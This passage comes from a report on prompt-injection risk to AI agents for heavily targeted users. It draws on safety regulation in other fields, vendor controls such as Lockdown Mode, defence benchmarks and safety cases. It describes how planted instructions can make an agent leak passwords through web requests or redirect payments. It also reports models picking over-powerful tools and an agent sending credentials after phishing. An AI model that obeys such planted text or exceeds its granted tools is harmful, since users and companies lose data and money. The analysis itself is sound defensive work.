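Better protection for one group can lead attackers to target another. If the developer in the example fully protected the small group and attackers spread their 50,000 attempts over the majority, the extra loss would be only about $100,000. But suppose 5,000 of the ordinary users were assistants and bookkeepers who could each lose $50,000. If attackers sent all 50,000 attempts to them, about 480 would become victims and lose about $24 million in total. Protecting the small group would still be worthwhile, but a calculation that assumes attackers don't change targets would greatly overstate the benefit.

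Attackers may already be moving in this way, but the evidence is mixed. Asia Times reports that hackers' thefts from decentralised finance (financial services that run as software on a blockchain) stayed low in 2024 and 2025, even as billions of dollars returned to these services. Chainalysis suggests that attackers may have turned to personal wallets and centralised exchanges instead. However, better security alone could explain the low thefts, and the total stolen from individuals fell by about half in 2025.

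A shift can even increase total harm, because attackers and defenders value targets differently. *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience* (2019) cites earlier work showing that protecting the targets attackers like most can push attackers towards targets that are worth less to them but more to the defender. For example, thieves who can no longer get money through a finance director's agent might try a developer's. They might earn less from stolen keys than from a fraudulent payment, while the company's customers lose far more.

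*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) shows how an attacker's private information complicates the choice of defence. In its example, a terrorist can try plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce the deaths to 100,000 for one plan or to 200,000 for both.

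If the attacker can find out in advance whether plan B will work, he will switch to plan A whenever it won't. Dividing the protection between the two plans then saves an expected 576,000 lives. Protecting only against plan B, the choice under a simple analysis because B looks more likely to succeed, saves 540,000. Prompt injection attackers can do similar research by practising on their own copy of an agent.

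Cox recommends calculating the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then choosing the defence that leaves the least harm after that response. For an AI agent, this would require estimates of what an attack on each group of users costs the attacker and how much it earns. When the defender doesn't know what attackers have learned, Brown and Cox suggest considering every plausible way attackers could divide their attacks between targets, then choosing the defence that leaves the least harm in the worst case.

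## How do other safety fields treat the most exposed person?

Long before AI agents existed, safety regulators had to decide whether to base their rules on the average person or the most exposed one. British industrial safety, radiation protection and aviation all look beyond the average person, but they differ in whom they protect and how close they come to covering the most extreme case.

### Workers and neighbours of British industry

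Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates risks from work, both to employees and to the public. It separates individual risk from societal risk. Individual risk is the chance that a given person will be harmed, usually expressed as the chance of death per year. Societal risk is the chance of an accident that harms many people at once, whoever they are. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) gives these upper limits:

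| Who is at risk | HSE regards the risk as unacceptable above |
|---|---|
| A worker | 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year |
| A member of the public on whom others impose the risk | 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year |
| People around a major industrial site, taken together | 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 50 or more |

If the risk to an individual is above a certain limit, the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) would rule out the activity whatever its benefits, unless the operator can make it safer or there are exceptional reasons to keep it. Below the limit, the operator must still reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE usually requires no further action once the individual risk is below about one in a million per year. HSE says the limit is based on equity and the rest of the scheme mainly on utility. Benefits to society can therefore justify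 a moderate risk to one person, but normally not an extreme one.

A site can pass the individual limit and fail the societal one. Suppose a chemical plant has 1,000 neighbours and a 1 in 4,000 chance per year of an accident that would kill 50 of them. Each neighbour's risk is 1 in 80,000, which is well within the limit for the public, but the plant fails the limit for large accidents.

An average can also hide people at much higher risk. In the late 1990s, the average yearly risk of death from the use of gas in Great Britain was 1 in 1,510,000. HSE still took action against landlords who skipped safety checks on gas heaters, because their tenants, many of them young, were at greater risk. HSE gives no figure for the tenants. The average amounts to about 38 deaths a year in a population of roughly 57 million. If all 38 had occurred among 300,000 tenants, each tenant's risk would have been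 about 1 in 7,900, which is over the limit, and the national average would have been the same.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) cannot assess everyone separately, so it assesses hypothetical people, such as the person most exposed to a hazard. It usually needs at least one hypothetical person for each exposed population. For a nuclear site, these might include a child who never leaves the nearest house and someone who eats the largest plausible amount of the most affected local food. Inspectors then check whether real people fit these descriptions, and may require stricter measures if real people don't. The method also prevents an employer from repeatedly replacing workers and arguing that none was exposed for long, because the hypothetical worker is assumed to stay in the job.

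HSE describes its limits as guidelines and says they "rarely bite" because most industries do much better. In construction, for example, the average risk of death in 1999/2000 was 1 in 21,438. The limits are therefore a last resort, and most of the protection comes from the duty to keep reducing risk. In June 2025, HSE said it was moving the framework to web pages and did not intend to change its principles.

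### People who live near a source of radiation

British law limits radiation doses to 1 millisievert a year for any member of the public and 20 for an adult employee, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (2002), the record of Parliament. A millisievert is a unit of radiation dose weighted by likely harm to health. Until 2000 the limits were 5 and 50.

Nobody can measure the radiation dose of everyone living near a nuclear site, so the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), which advises governments, recommends estimating the dose of a "representative person". ICRPaedia's *Representative person* (2019) defines this as someone whose dose is representative of the most highly exposed people in a group, leaving out extreme habits.

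Suppose a plant releases small amounts of radioactive material into the sea. Most residents rarely eat local fish, 200 people in fishing families eat it every day, and one man eats almost nothing else. The representative person is a typical member of the fishing families. If that person receives 1.5 millisieverts a year, the plant fails to meet the limit of 1 millisievert, even though the average resident receives only 0.01.

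Assessors have good reasons not to use the man who eats almost nothing but fish. If they did, the plant's permitted releases would depend on one person's diet, and an assessor could always imagine someone with a stranger one. The limit is also low enough that going slightly over it makes little difference to anyone's health. According to slides from an ICRP (2004) task group, the aim was to keep the "vast majority" of the public below the limit. The group was considering the 95th percentile as a guide to choosing the representative person, which would leave up to 1 person in 20 with a higher dose.

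Regulators also allow each site only part of the 1 millisievert limit, and that part varies by country and type of site. The translator's preface to the Korean edition of ICRP's *Assessing dose of the representative person* explains that they do this because the same person may receive radiation from other sites, including ones that don't exist yet.

### Passengers on a flight with a hidden fault

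Aviation regulators express most risks as an average per flight hour. *System Design and Analysis* (2024) is the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on how manufacturers can comply with its rules. Its target for a failure that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, is a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour.

But some flights are much more dangerous than the average. For example, a backup part may have failed unnoticed, so that one more failure would bring the aircraft down. The FAA (2006) called the risk under such conditions "specific risk", as distinct from average risk. A working group set up by the same FAA notice defined it in 2010 as the risk on a given flight due to a particular condition.

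FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule for manufacturers seeking approval of new large aircraft, limits both. Every catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable on average, and no single failure may cause one. If two failures together would be catastrophic, and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must also show that:

- adding further protection against faults is impractical
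- once one hidden failure has occurred, the remaining risk of catastrophe is "remote", which the guidance puts at about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour or less
- the hidden failures that could combine with any one further failure have a total probability of at most 1 in 1,000.

Three invented designs show what these conditions add. In each, a catastrophe happens only if a backup part has a hidden fault and the main part then fails. If the failures are independent, the average risk per hour is roughly the chance that the backup has a fault multiplied by the chance per hour that the main part fails.

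| | Design A | Design B | Design C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the backup has a hidden fault | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 |
| Chance per hour that the main part fails | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Average risk of catastrophe per hour | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |
| Result, if further protection is impractical | Passes | Fails, because flights with the fault are too dangerous | Fails, because too many flights have the fault |

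All three designs meet the average target. But in design B, anyone on a flight with the hidden fault faces a million times the average risk. The manufacturer would have to make the main part more reliable before the FAA could approve the design. For design C, more frequent inspections of the backup might be enough. The FAA says its earlier rules did not prevent it from approving an aircraft with a hidden fault that could combine with another to cause an accident.

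Members of the working group recorded seven dissenting opinions on how to treat hidden faults. Manufacturers and regulators had been negotiating limits on the remaining risk aircraft by aircraft, and the limits ranged from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million. The group saw consistency as the main benefit of a common rule and did not identify a measurable gain in safety. Its report is therefore better evidence that regulators consider a limit on average risk insufficient than that the extra limits save lives.

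The FAA also measures fleet risk and individual risk separately when it assesses faults discovered in aircraft already in service. The measures appear in its draft *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, which it had released for comment by March 2025, according to MARPA's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025). For aircraft carrying at least 150 people, the guideline for the whole fleet is three expected deaths over its remaining life. The guideline for an individual is a 1 in 10 million chance of death per flight hour. Officials consider both when they decide whether a fault is a safety issue.

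A small fleet can meet the fleet guideline but miss the individual one. Suppose ten aircraft each carry 150 people and have 5,000 flight hours left, and a fault gives everyone on board a 2 in 10 million chance of death per hour. The expected number of deaths is 1.5, half the fleet guideline, but each passenger's risk is twice the individual guideline. If part of a fleet is more dangerous than the rest, analysts add up the expected deaths from every part, but use the most dangerous part's figure for individual risk.

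Like the ICRP, the FAA limits how extreme a worst case can be. Analysts may combine several dangerous conditions only if they show statistically that at least ten future flights will encounter all of them at once.

### What carries over to prompt injection

Engineers developed these methods for hazards that have no aims. The dose in a fishing village doesn't depend on the villagers' wealth, and a valve isn't more likely to fail because a finance director is on board. Prompt injection attackers can look for wealthy or high-privilege users and learn from failed attempts.

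The aviation averages multiply the probabilities of separate failures, which works only if one failure doesn't make the other more likely. The FAA already advises manufacturers to look for common causes that could produce several failures together, and an attacker can create one on purpose. Suppose a model follows the instructions in 1% of planted texts and a separate filter misses 1%. If the failures were independent, 1 text in 10,000 would get past both. But an attacker who practises on a private copy of the agent can look for a text that gets past both.

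A cut-off at the 95th percentile would also be a mistake. In the earlier example of an agent with a million users, the heavily attacked group makes up only 0.1% of users, so the user at the 95th percentile belongs to the majority, who face little risk. Leaving out the extreme is reasonable for radiation if the people left out receive only slightly higher doses, but with prompt injection they may suffer nearly all the losses. A developer can still use a representative person by first identifying the exposed group, such as people who approve payments, and then describing a typical member of it.

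Exposure is harder to measure too. Scientists can test fish for radioactivity and ask people what they eat, and airlines record flight hours and failed parts, but there are no comparable records for attacks on agents. When the likelihood of an event is very uncertain, HSE assumes it will happen and concentrates on the consequences. For an agent, that means assuming the prompt injection succeeds and asking what the attacker could do next, much as David C of the NCSC recommends. But this approach treats a user whom nobody attacks the same as one who is attacked every week, so it can justify restrictions that some people don't need.

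Hypothetical people are useful here because a developer can describe them without knowing who the real targets are. For example, a developer might describe a financial controller who can approve payments and whose agent reads one planted text a week. Customers could then compare their own staff with that description. The rule about replaced workers has a parallel in shared mailboxes, such as an accounts-payable address. If ten people each use the mailbox for an hour a day, each person's exposure looks small, but an attacker can reach the mailbox at any time.

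These descriptions would go out of date faster than those for a nuclear site. A dose estimate holds until the plant or its neighbours' habits change, but attackers may switch to another group because the developer has protected the first one. HSE expects operators to review tolerable risks periodically; a developer would have to review them more often and include groups that were not attractive targets at the last review.

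The stricter limit for people who have a risk imposed on them carries over well to AI agents. Someone who connects an agent to his own cryptocurrency wallet chooses the risk and gets the benefit, so there is a reasonable argument for letting him accept more risk. The people who run a developer's code had no say in whether she used a coding agent. Dividing a limit between sources also makes sense, because an executive may use separate agents for email, browsing and documents, and an attack on any of them could succeed.

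HSE's numerical limits don't carry over to prompt injection because they concern death, which is equally severe for everyone. A successful injection may do one user no harm and lose another a company's payroll, so a limit of 1 in 10,000 might be far too strict for the first user and too lax for the second.

Two limits are still useful for prompt injection, one for the most exposed group and one for total harm. Neither depends on whether the harm is deliberate, and each covers a case that the other can miss. In the example with a million users, the agent would fail a 1% limit on anyone's yearly chance of a successful attack because of the small, heavily attacked group, even though the average chance is only 0.14%. If the agent had a billion ordinary users and no heavily attacked ones, everyone would be well within that limit, but together they would still lose about $200 million a year.

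## What protection is offered to high-risk users, and what does it cost them?

A developer who knows that a few users bear most of the risk can offer them a more restricted agent. OpenAI does this with Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that disables many of ChatGPT's external connections. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have controls that provide some of the same protection. Most of these measures remove useful functionality, and many are off until the user or an administrator turns them on.

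### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode on February 13, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), it is for a small number of people, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and most users don't need it. At first, only companies, schools and healthcare providers on certain plans could use it. On June 4, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts and to businesses that manage their own subscriptions.

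Lockdown Mode blocks the last step of a data theft, when the stolen information leaves OpenAI's systems. Suppose a planted instruction tells ChatGPT to find a password in the user's email and then open a web address that ends with that password. The attacker's server records every address requested, so the attacker gets the password even if the page is empty. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads only cached pages, which are copies that OpenAI has already stored, so browsing sends no request outside OpenAI's network.

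Other features can carry data out too. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the current help page, lists these changes:

| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Cached pages only, so results may be old or missing |
| Images | ChatGPT can't fetch images from the web and may not show any in ordinary replies |
| Deep research (long automated searches that end in a report) | Off |
| Agent mode (ChatGPT carries out tasks itself) | Off |
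| Code written in Canvas, an editing workspace | Can't connect to the network |
| File downloads for data analysis | Off, but users can still upload files themselves |
| Connected apps on personal accounts | No live access or changes that conflict with the mode's protections; personal finance and shopping features are off |

Users keep ChatGPT's memory and can still generate images. Those with personal accounts can also turn the mode off for a single chat.

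In a company that manages its employees' accounts, an administrator creates a Lockdown Mode role and assigns people to it. A restricted feature stays blocked even if another of the person's roles allows it. The administrator also chooses which connected apps these employees can use, and which actions within each app, because the mode doesn't disable every app automatically. OpenAI advises against letting an agent write anything an attacker could see, because a comment in a shared document can leak a password as easily as a web request can.

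These choices matter to a finance director because Lockdown Mode mainly defends against data theft. If the administrator leaves a payment tool switched on, the mode won't necessarily stop a fraudulent payment. It also doesn't keep planted instructions from reaching the model. An instruction in a cached page or an uploaded contract can still distort ChatGPT's summary, and an executive might act on that summary.

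Lockdown Mode also does not change network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It gives developers little protection while they write code, even though criminals are better known to have attacked developers' agents than those of any other group.

Willison (2026), an independent developer, wrote that the mode "looks really good". Its restrictions are deterministic, but the software that enforces them can have faults. In November, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that researchers at the security company Check Point had found a way around the mode and that OpenAI had fixed the flaw.

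Along with the mode, OpenAI introduced "Elevated Risk" labels for a few features whose network access creates risks that the industry hasn't fully dealt with. The labels appear in ChatGPT, Codex and the Atlas browser. For example, a developer who gives Codex internet access sees the label and an explanation of what will change, what could go wrong and when the access is appropriate. The label depends on the feature, not the user, so a student sees the same warning as someone who maintains software that millions of people run. OpenAI plans to remove each label once safeguards have reduced the risk enough for general use, which could happen well before the feature is safe enough for the maintainer.

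OpenAI's other setting for people at increased risk, Advanced Account Security, makes it harder for a criminal to sign in as the user by replacing passwords with passkeys or physical security keys. A user who loses all of these and the recovery keys may lose the account for good. The setting doesn't stop prompt injection, which works through an agent that the real user has signed in to. OpenAI also doesn't offer it on enterprise accounts, which a finance director is likely to use at work.

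### What Microsoft, Anthropic and Google offer

Microsoft's nearest equivalent is a rule that stops Copilot, its office assistant, from reading email sent from outside the organisation. Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) suggests that administrators who don't want to apply it to everyone could limit it to likely targets such as executives. An attack like EchoLeak would then fail because Copilot could not read the outsider's email.

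The executive can still read the message, but Copilot can't find it, summarise it or use it in an answer. The rule also applies to old messages, so Copilot may suddenly answer a familiar question differently. The rule checks only the sender's domain, so it can treat sister companies as outsiders and would not stop an attack sent from a colleague's hijacked account. It is in public preview, and Microsoft plans to release it generally in late January 2027.

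Microsoft (2026) has also added a filter to Defender, its email security product, that quarantines messages it identifies with high confidence as prompt injection. The filter has little downside for customers. It has been on by default since July, but only for those with Defender for Office 365 Plan 2 or Microsoft 365 E5 subscriptions.

Anthropic leaves more of the decision to users. Its guide *Use Claude Cowork safely* describes no special mode for high-risk people, but advises users to keep financial documents out of the agent's reach and to approve actions by hand when a task involves sensitive accounts or would be hard to undo. By default, Cowork asks permission before permanently deleting a file, but this protection doesn't apply when Claude operates the user's screen directly.

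Anthropic says companies with an Enterprise plan can also restrict Cowork to chosen groups of employees. They can block Claude from reading files and emails with certain sensitivity labels, but Anthropic promises this only on a "best-effort basis" in *Block files and email by sensitivity label, now generally available*, so Claude could still read a labelled merger plan.

Google lists five layers of protection for its Gemini assistant, including filters for planted instructions, the removal of suspicious links and requests for the user's confirmation. None of the five is specifically for high-risk users.

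None of these companies seems to have published how many people use its optional controls, so outsiders can't tell whether the people attackers target most use them.

### Restrictions that hold when the model is deceived

Google points out that fixed restrictions in ordinary software don't account for context, so they can make an agent much less useful. How much usefulness the agent loses depends on the kind of restriction.

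One option is to give the agent fewer or weaker tools. An agent that answers questions about a calendar needs to read the calendar, not the whole office account. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models choose narrower tools on their own. Each of its 544 simulated scenarios offered three narrow tools and three more powerful ones. Any of the six could complete the task, but the narrow ones sometimes failed with temporary faults such as connection errors.

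Six of the eleven models used a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of scenarios. The highest rate was 64.9%, for the small model Qwen3-8B, while GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet stayed below 10%. Tool failures made this more common. GPT-5.2 picked a powerful tool straight away in 5 scenarios, and in another 48 after one or two narrow tools had failed. Telling models to prefer narrow tools helped, but less once tools began to fail. Special training cut Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%.

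Although its scenarios contained no attacks and newer models may do better, the study gives good reason to remove unnecessary tools instead of trusting the agent not to use them. This matters most for high-privilege users, whose accounts can give an agent the most powerful tools.

Designers can also separate reading outside content from acting on the user's accounts, the combination that prompt injection exploits. A payment system could split these abilities between two programs:

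1. A model with no tools reads the supplier's invoice and returns only the supplier's name, the invoice number and the amount.
2. Ordinary software looks up the supplier's bank account in the company's own records, checks the amount against the order and prepares the payment.

Hidden instructions to pay into a new account have no effect, because the software never takes an account number from the invoice. The drawback is that a supplier who really has changed banks must wait for an employee to check and update the records.

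A third safeguard is to require a person's approval before the agent does anything irreversible, but this works only if the person pays attention. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved about 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't show how many approvals were mistakes. The paper also reports that users paid less attention to each request as the requests multiplied, so it is better to ask rarely and to show the detail that matters, such as "this supplier's bank account is new".

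Attackers can also deceive the user along with the agent. In an Anthropic exercise that InfoQ (2026) describes, a phishing message persuaded an employee to instruct Claude Code to send cloud passwords to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. This was not indirect prompt injection, because the employee gave the instruction, but limits on which files the agent can read and where it can send data would help against both kinds of attack.

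### A test of prompts, allowlists and policy gates

*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib et al., 2026) compared several of these defences on agents that help run computer networks. These agents read tickets, alerts and chat messages, and can look up logs or change a device's configuration. The researchers planted instructions in the text the agents read. Half of the 80 attacks were obvious, such as an order to ignore policy, and half were plausible, such as a fake approval from a manager. They ran every attack on three small models, for 240 trials per defence.

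They also included ten configuration changes that the organisation had really approved, to see whether each defence would let them through. These are the main results:

| Defence | Unsafe actions, obvious attacks | Unsafe actions, plausible attacks | Unsafe actions, all attacks | Approved changes made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.50% | 97.50% | 82.50% | 100% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 13.45% | 37.82% | 25.63% | 100% |
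| Second check by the same model | 5.00% | 15.00% | 10.00% | Not tested |
| Fixed allowlist | 5.00% | 5.00% | 5.00% | 0% |
| Policy gate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The fixed allowlist permits only certain tools and leaves out the one for changing configurations. It blocked every configuration change, whether approved or not, so it would be useless to an engineer whose job includes making changes. The remaining 5% of unsafe actions were requests for the internal network map, which the list still permitted.

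The policy gate is ordinary software that checks each proposed change against a separate approval record. The tool, device, change and time must all match. A claim in a message that a manager has approved the change makes no difference, because the gate doesn't read the message.

Safety instructions failed nearly three times as often against plausible attacks as against obvious ones, and plausible attacks are closer to what a well-prepared attacker would write for a specific target. The allowlist worked equally well against both, and the gate stopped both. A deterministic restriction doesn't become weaker because an attacker has studied the victim, unless the attacker finds a fault in the restriction. The effectiveness of safety instructions also depended heavily on the model. With them, Qwen2.5-7B still took an unsafe action in 63.75% of attacks, compared with 3.75% for Llama3.1-8B.

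The gate blocked every unapproved change, but none of the attacks could alter the approval record, so any correctly built gate would have done the same. The trials mostly confirm that the software worked. The researchers give an upper limit of 1.58% on the rate of unsafe actions, but this limit does not apply to an attacker who can change the record. The scenarios were also synthetic, and the models were much smaller than those in commercial agents.

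A finance director's company could build a similar gate for payments, which would check each one against an approved order and a bank account on file. The director's agent must not be able to edit either record. If it could, an attacker would have it add a false account and then pay money into it. The director therefore can't delegate updating those records to the agent.

### People at high risk may lose the most

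The features that Lockdown Mode removes are often the ones its intended users value most. An executive with little time benefits from an agent that reads current news and compiles reports. A finance director needs help with suppliers' emailed invoices, but Microsoft's rule would hide those emails from her agent. Anthropic strongly advises against letting Cowork use a browser for anything involving sensitive information, which rules out much of her work.

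As a rough test, a restricted mode is worth having if the losses it prevents exceed the value of the time it takes up. In the earlier example, the director received ten attacks a year and had an expected annual loss of $8,800. Suppose the mode would prevent 80% of that, or $7,040, and her time is worth $100 an hour. The mode is then worth having if it takes up less than about 70 hours of her time a year, or 80 minutes a week. The intern's expected loss was only $10. With the same 80% reduction, and his time worth $20 an hour, the mode would have to take up less than 24 minutes a year to be worth having.

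The company would bear most of the loss from a fraudulent payment, but the director has to do without the features every day, so she may try to get around the restriction, for example by forwarding a supplier's message to a personal account and asking another agent to handle it. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that a company's controls don't apply to personal accounts, and recommends technical measures to stop employees switching to them. A restriction that is too inconvenient can leave the company less safe than a milder one that employees accept.

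Users can turn off Lockdown Mode for one chat, which makes it easier to use, but they are most likely to do so when they need live web pages or connected apps, which an attacker also needs. A safer arrangement is to use two agents, one that can browse the web but has no access to private data, and one that can read private data but can't contact outsiders. The director could research a new supplier with the first and work on payroll with the second. She would keep both features but lose the convenience of having them in one agent.

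### Who gets protected

An optional mode protects people only if someone realises that they need it. People who work as personal assistants, for example, may not think of themselves as targets. Administrators can decide which employees need the mode, but they may choose the wrong ones if they go by rank. OpenAI's examples of high-risk users are executives and security teams, yet in Symantec's data attackers singled out support staff more strongly than executives.

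People with personal accounts have to judge their own risk. A private cryptocurrency holder has no administrator to do this for him, and may not know that a data leak has put his name on a criminal's list. Developers' descriptions of the threat can also discourage people from using protections. When Lockdown Mode reached personal accounts, OpenAI said in its FAQ that prompt injection "is not currently a major risk", according to The Decoder. In the current version, OpenAI calls it a known security risk.

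The group that needs protection can grow beyond the people a program was designed for. Google launched its Advanced Protection Program in 2017 for people such as journalists, activists and political campaigners, mainly to protect their accounts from takeover. Impress Watch's *一億総“標的”時代 Googleアカウントを「高度な保護」で死守する* (2026) now recommends it to the general public in Japan. It argues that huge leaks of personal data have exposed much of the population to phishing, and experts warn that relying on people to notice suspicious emails will soon stop working. The argument against relying on people to notice attacks also applies to agents, since a user may never see the hidden text that an agent reads.

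The alternative is to protect everyone by default and let people opt out. In the earlier example with a million users, suppose one in five of the 1,000 heavily attacked users opts in to a mode that prevents all losses. That saves $39.5 million a year. If the mode were on for everyone and nobody turned it off, it would save nearly $198 million, but all million users would lose some features. If those features are worth $50 a year to the average user, the cost is $50 million and the default is clearly better. If they are worth $200, the default costs more than it saves.

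Lockdown Mode removes so much functionality that it would probably fail this test as a default for everyone. Milder restrictions might pass, such as asking the user before an agent pays an account for the first time. Most users would rarely notice such a rule, and nobody would have to identify the targets in advance.

Current defaults sometimes give the least protection to people who have no administrator. Anthropic says that new Cowork tasks on individual and Team plans start in a mode that approves actions automatically after Claude has checked them for safety, while those on Enterprise plans start with manual approval. A wealthy individual who keeps the default settings therefore starts with less human oversight than a junior employee on an Enterprise plan. Anthropic has also done the opposite in one case, according to InfoQ, by isolating Cowork more strictly than its coding agent because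 Cowork's users are less able to judge whether a command is safe.

Developers could also base the default on what an agent can do. When a user connects a wallet, a payment system or a shared code repository, the software could turn on the relevant restriction and explain how to remove it. This would protect an assistant with payment rights as well as a finance director, without anyone checking job titles. It would still miss people whose most valuable access is hidden in ordinary data, such as the senior engineer's assistant with a dozen passwords in her inbox.

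## How should a safety case treat the most attractive targets?

A limit on the risk to the most exposed group, like the individual risk limits in other safety fields, protects people only if a developer can show that an agent meets it. No published safety case appears to show this for prompt injection, or to report injection risk separately for different groups of users. The most detailed ones address misuse by a model's own users.

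### What existing safety cases cover

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) works through an argument that an AI assistant adds no more than an agreed amount of large-scale harm. The attacker is one of the assistant's own users, a novice with less than $30,000 who wants help with something dangerous. The developer pays a red team to get around the safeguards and records how many harmful requests the team gets answered and how long that takes. The developer then multiplies the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the average damage, as in the expected-loss calculation for prompt injection.

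The chance of success depends on how long an attacker persists, so the developer averages it over the amounts of time attackers are willing to spend. The developer does this calculation with and without the assistant, and the difference is the harm the assistant adds. The formula can give the right total, but it doesn't show who is harmed.

The argument also relies on the attacker being a user, because one of its safeguards is banning the accounts of people who make dangerous requests. In a prompt injection attack, the account belongs to the victim. A ban could interrupt an attacker who practises on his own copy of the agent, but it couldn't stop him from emailing the finished injection to a finance director.

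Prompt injection can also do harm faster than the misuse Clymer and colleagues consider. They give the developer a month to respond when safeguards weaken. In their simulation, risk takes three months to pass the threshold after someone discovers a way around all the safeguards, because a novice needs a long time to carry out the harm. A fraudulent payment takes minutes. Suppose someone finds an injection that works 44% of the time, the rate in the weak scenarios of Anthropic's browser test. A user who receives it once a week has a 90% chance of falling victim within four weeks, before the developer's month is up. Clymer and colleagues leave open how to handle threats that move this fast.

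Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, pay more attention to victims. Their template supports the claim that a model isn't capable enough to make cyberattacks much more dangerous. It defines each danger by its attacker, method and target, with targets ranging from well-defended national infrastructure to easy ones. But these are targets that someone attacks with the model's help, not people who use the model.

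The template starts from the easiest attacks, because a model that can't help a beginner with a simple attack probably can't help with a harder one. For prompt injection, a developer would have to start from the hardest attacks. An agent that resists an expert who has studied a finance director will probably resist a crude instruction on a web page, but resisting the crude instruction doesn't show that it would resist the expert.

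More general frameworks don't distinguish between users either. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides templates for AI systems, including agents, and mentions prompt injection as a behaviour that emerges only in realistic testing. *ADEPTS* (2025), a framework for describing what agents can do, defines tiers of safety against prompt injection by the kind of harm the agent can prevent. A coding agent could therefore earn the same tier whether its user is a student or the maintainer of widely used software.

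Anthropic told NIST in March 2026 that the more an agent can reach, the more protection it needs. Willison agrees with Rehberger that anyone whose agent might attract an attacker should run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can access. Both imply that some users need more protection than others, but neither includes a way to prove that a given user has enough.

Such a proof has no accepted format. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) report in *Securing AI Agent Systems* that NIST received over 80 substantive comments on its notice about agent security. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found widespread agreement in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* that established security principles still apply to agents but need adapting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the market for agents as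 generally lacking transparency and standard safety practices.

A developer could extend a safety case to the most attractive targets in four ways:

| Strategy | Claim | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | The agent is acceptably safe for everyone who does not use it to make payments, manage cryptocurrency or change shared code. | The developer blocks these uses, and organisations don't work around the block. |
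| Group-by-group claims | In every user group, the yearly chance of a serious loss is below the limit for that group. | The developer tests the agent for each group, and organisations assign their staff to groups. |
| Reference user | A financial controller whom a capable attacker pursues for a year has less than a 1% chance of a serious loss. | The developer commissions the tests, and organisations keep the settings that the testers used. |
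| Bounded damage | Even if an attacker chooses everything the agent tries to do, the loss cannot exceed a stated amount. | The developer builds the limits, and the organisation or user decides how strict they are. |

### Excluding high-risk users or uses

A developer can limit the scope of a safety case to exclude people it can't yet protect. Anthropic similarly limited the initial release of Claude in Chrome, its browser agent, to about a thousand subscribers because it wanted experienced users to try it first. But experienced users may still be attractive targets, and some may have more to steal than beginners do.

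The developer needs evidence that the excluded people are not using the agent. In the earlier example with a million users, the 999,000 ordinary users together lose an expected $200,000 a year, while each of the 1,000 heavily attacked users loses an expected $197,500. If just one of the heavily attacked users keeps using the agent after being excluded, the expected total almost doubles. If a hundred do, the total rises to about $20 million, or 100 times the figure in the safety case.

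Excluding the most attractive targets in the terms of use would not keep them out. Many people never read the terms, and others start approving payments long after they signed up. Feakins and colleagues discuss "paper safety", the danger that a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that merely confirms what its writers want to hear. A safety case that relies on an exclusion nobody enforces is a good example.

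The best approach is for the safety case to exclude certain uses instead of certain people, and for software to enforce the exclusion. For example, if the agent has no payment tool and can't connect to one, the developer doesn't need to know which users are finance directors, and testers can check that the block works.

This answers the objection only for access that software can recognise. An agent that searches old email may find a password to a payment system. OpenAI points out that an agent working in a web browser can take many of the same actions as its user, including sending money. For these agents the objection still applies, and the developer would have to block particular websites or keep the agent out of the user's accounts.

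Excluding these users also doesn't protect them. A finance director who can't use one agent for payments may choose another whose developer has made no safety case.

### A separate claim for each group

If a safety case made a separate claim for each group of users, a finance director could learn the risk to people like her, which is what she most wants to know. Such claims also require the most evidence, because each group needs its own figures for the number of attacks, their success rate and the losses.

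A safety claim is hardest to support for the people who need it most, because they are attacked more often. If the limit for every group is a 1% yearly chance of a successful attack, the developer would need the 15,000 or so successful defences calculated earlier for people who face fifty attacks a year, but only about 300 for people who face one. The trials also have to resemble the group's work, because an agent's performance on marketing emails is weak evidence of how it handles invoices.

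The claim also fails if attackers move to another group, because that group's figures are then out of date.

Developers also may not know who belongs in which group. They could ask users about their jobs and wealth, or scan their messages for clues, but both would intrude on users' privacy. A list of wealthy users would be worth stealing, as the compromise of French tax records showed.

Grouping accounts by what the agent can do avoids most of this problem. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, states that the potential damage from a failure scales directly with the permissions a user has granted. A developer can see that an account has a payment tool without knowing whose account it is. An employer knows which staff approve payments and can put them in the right group without telling the developer their names.

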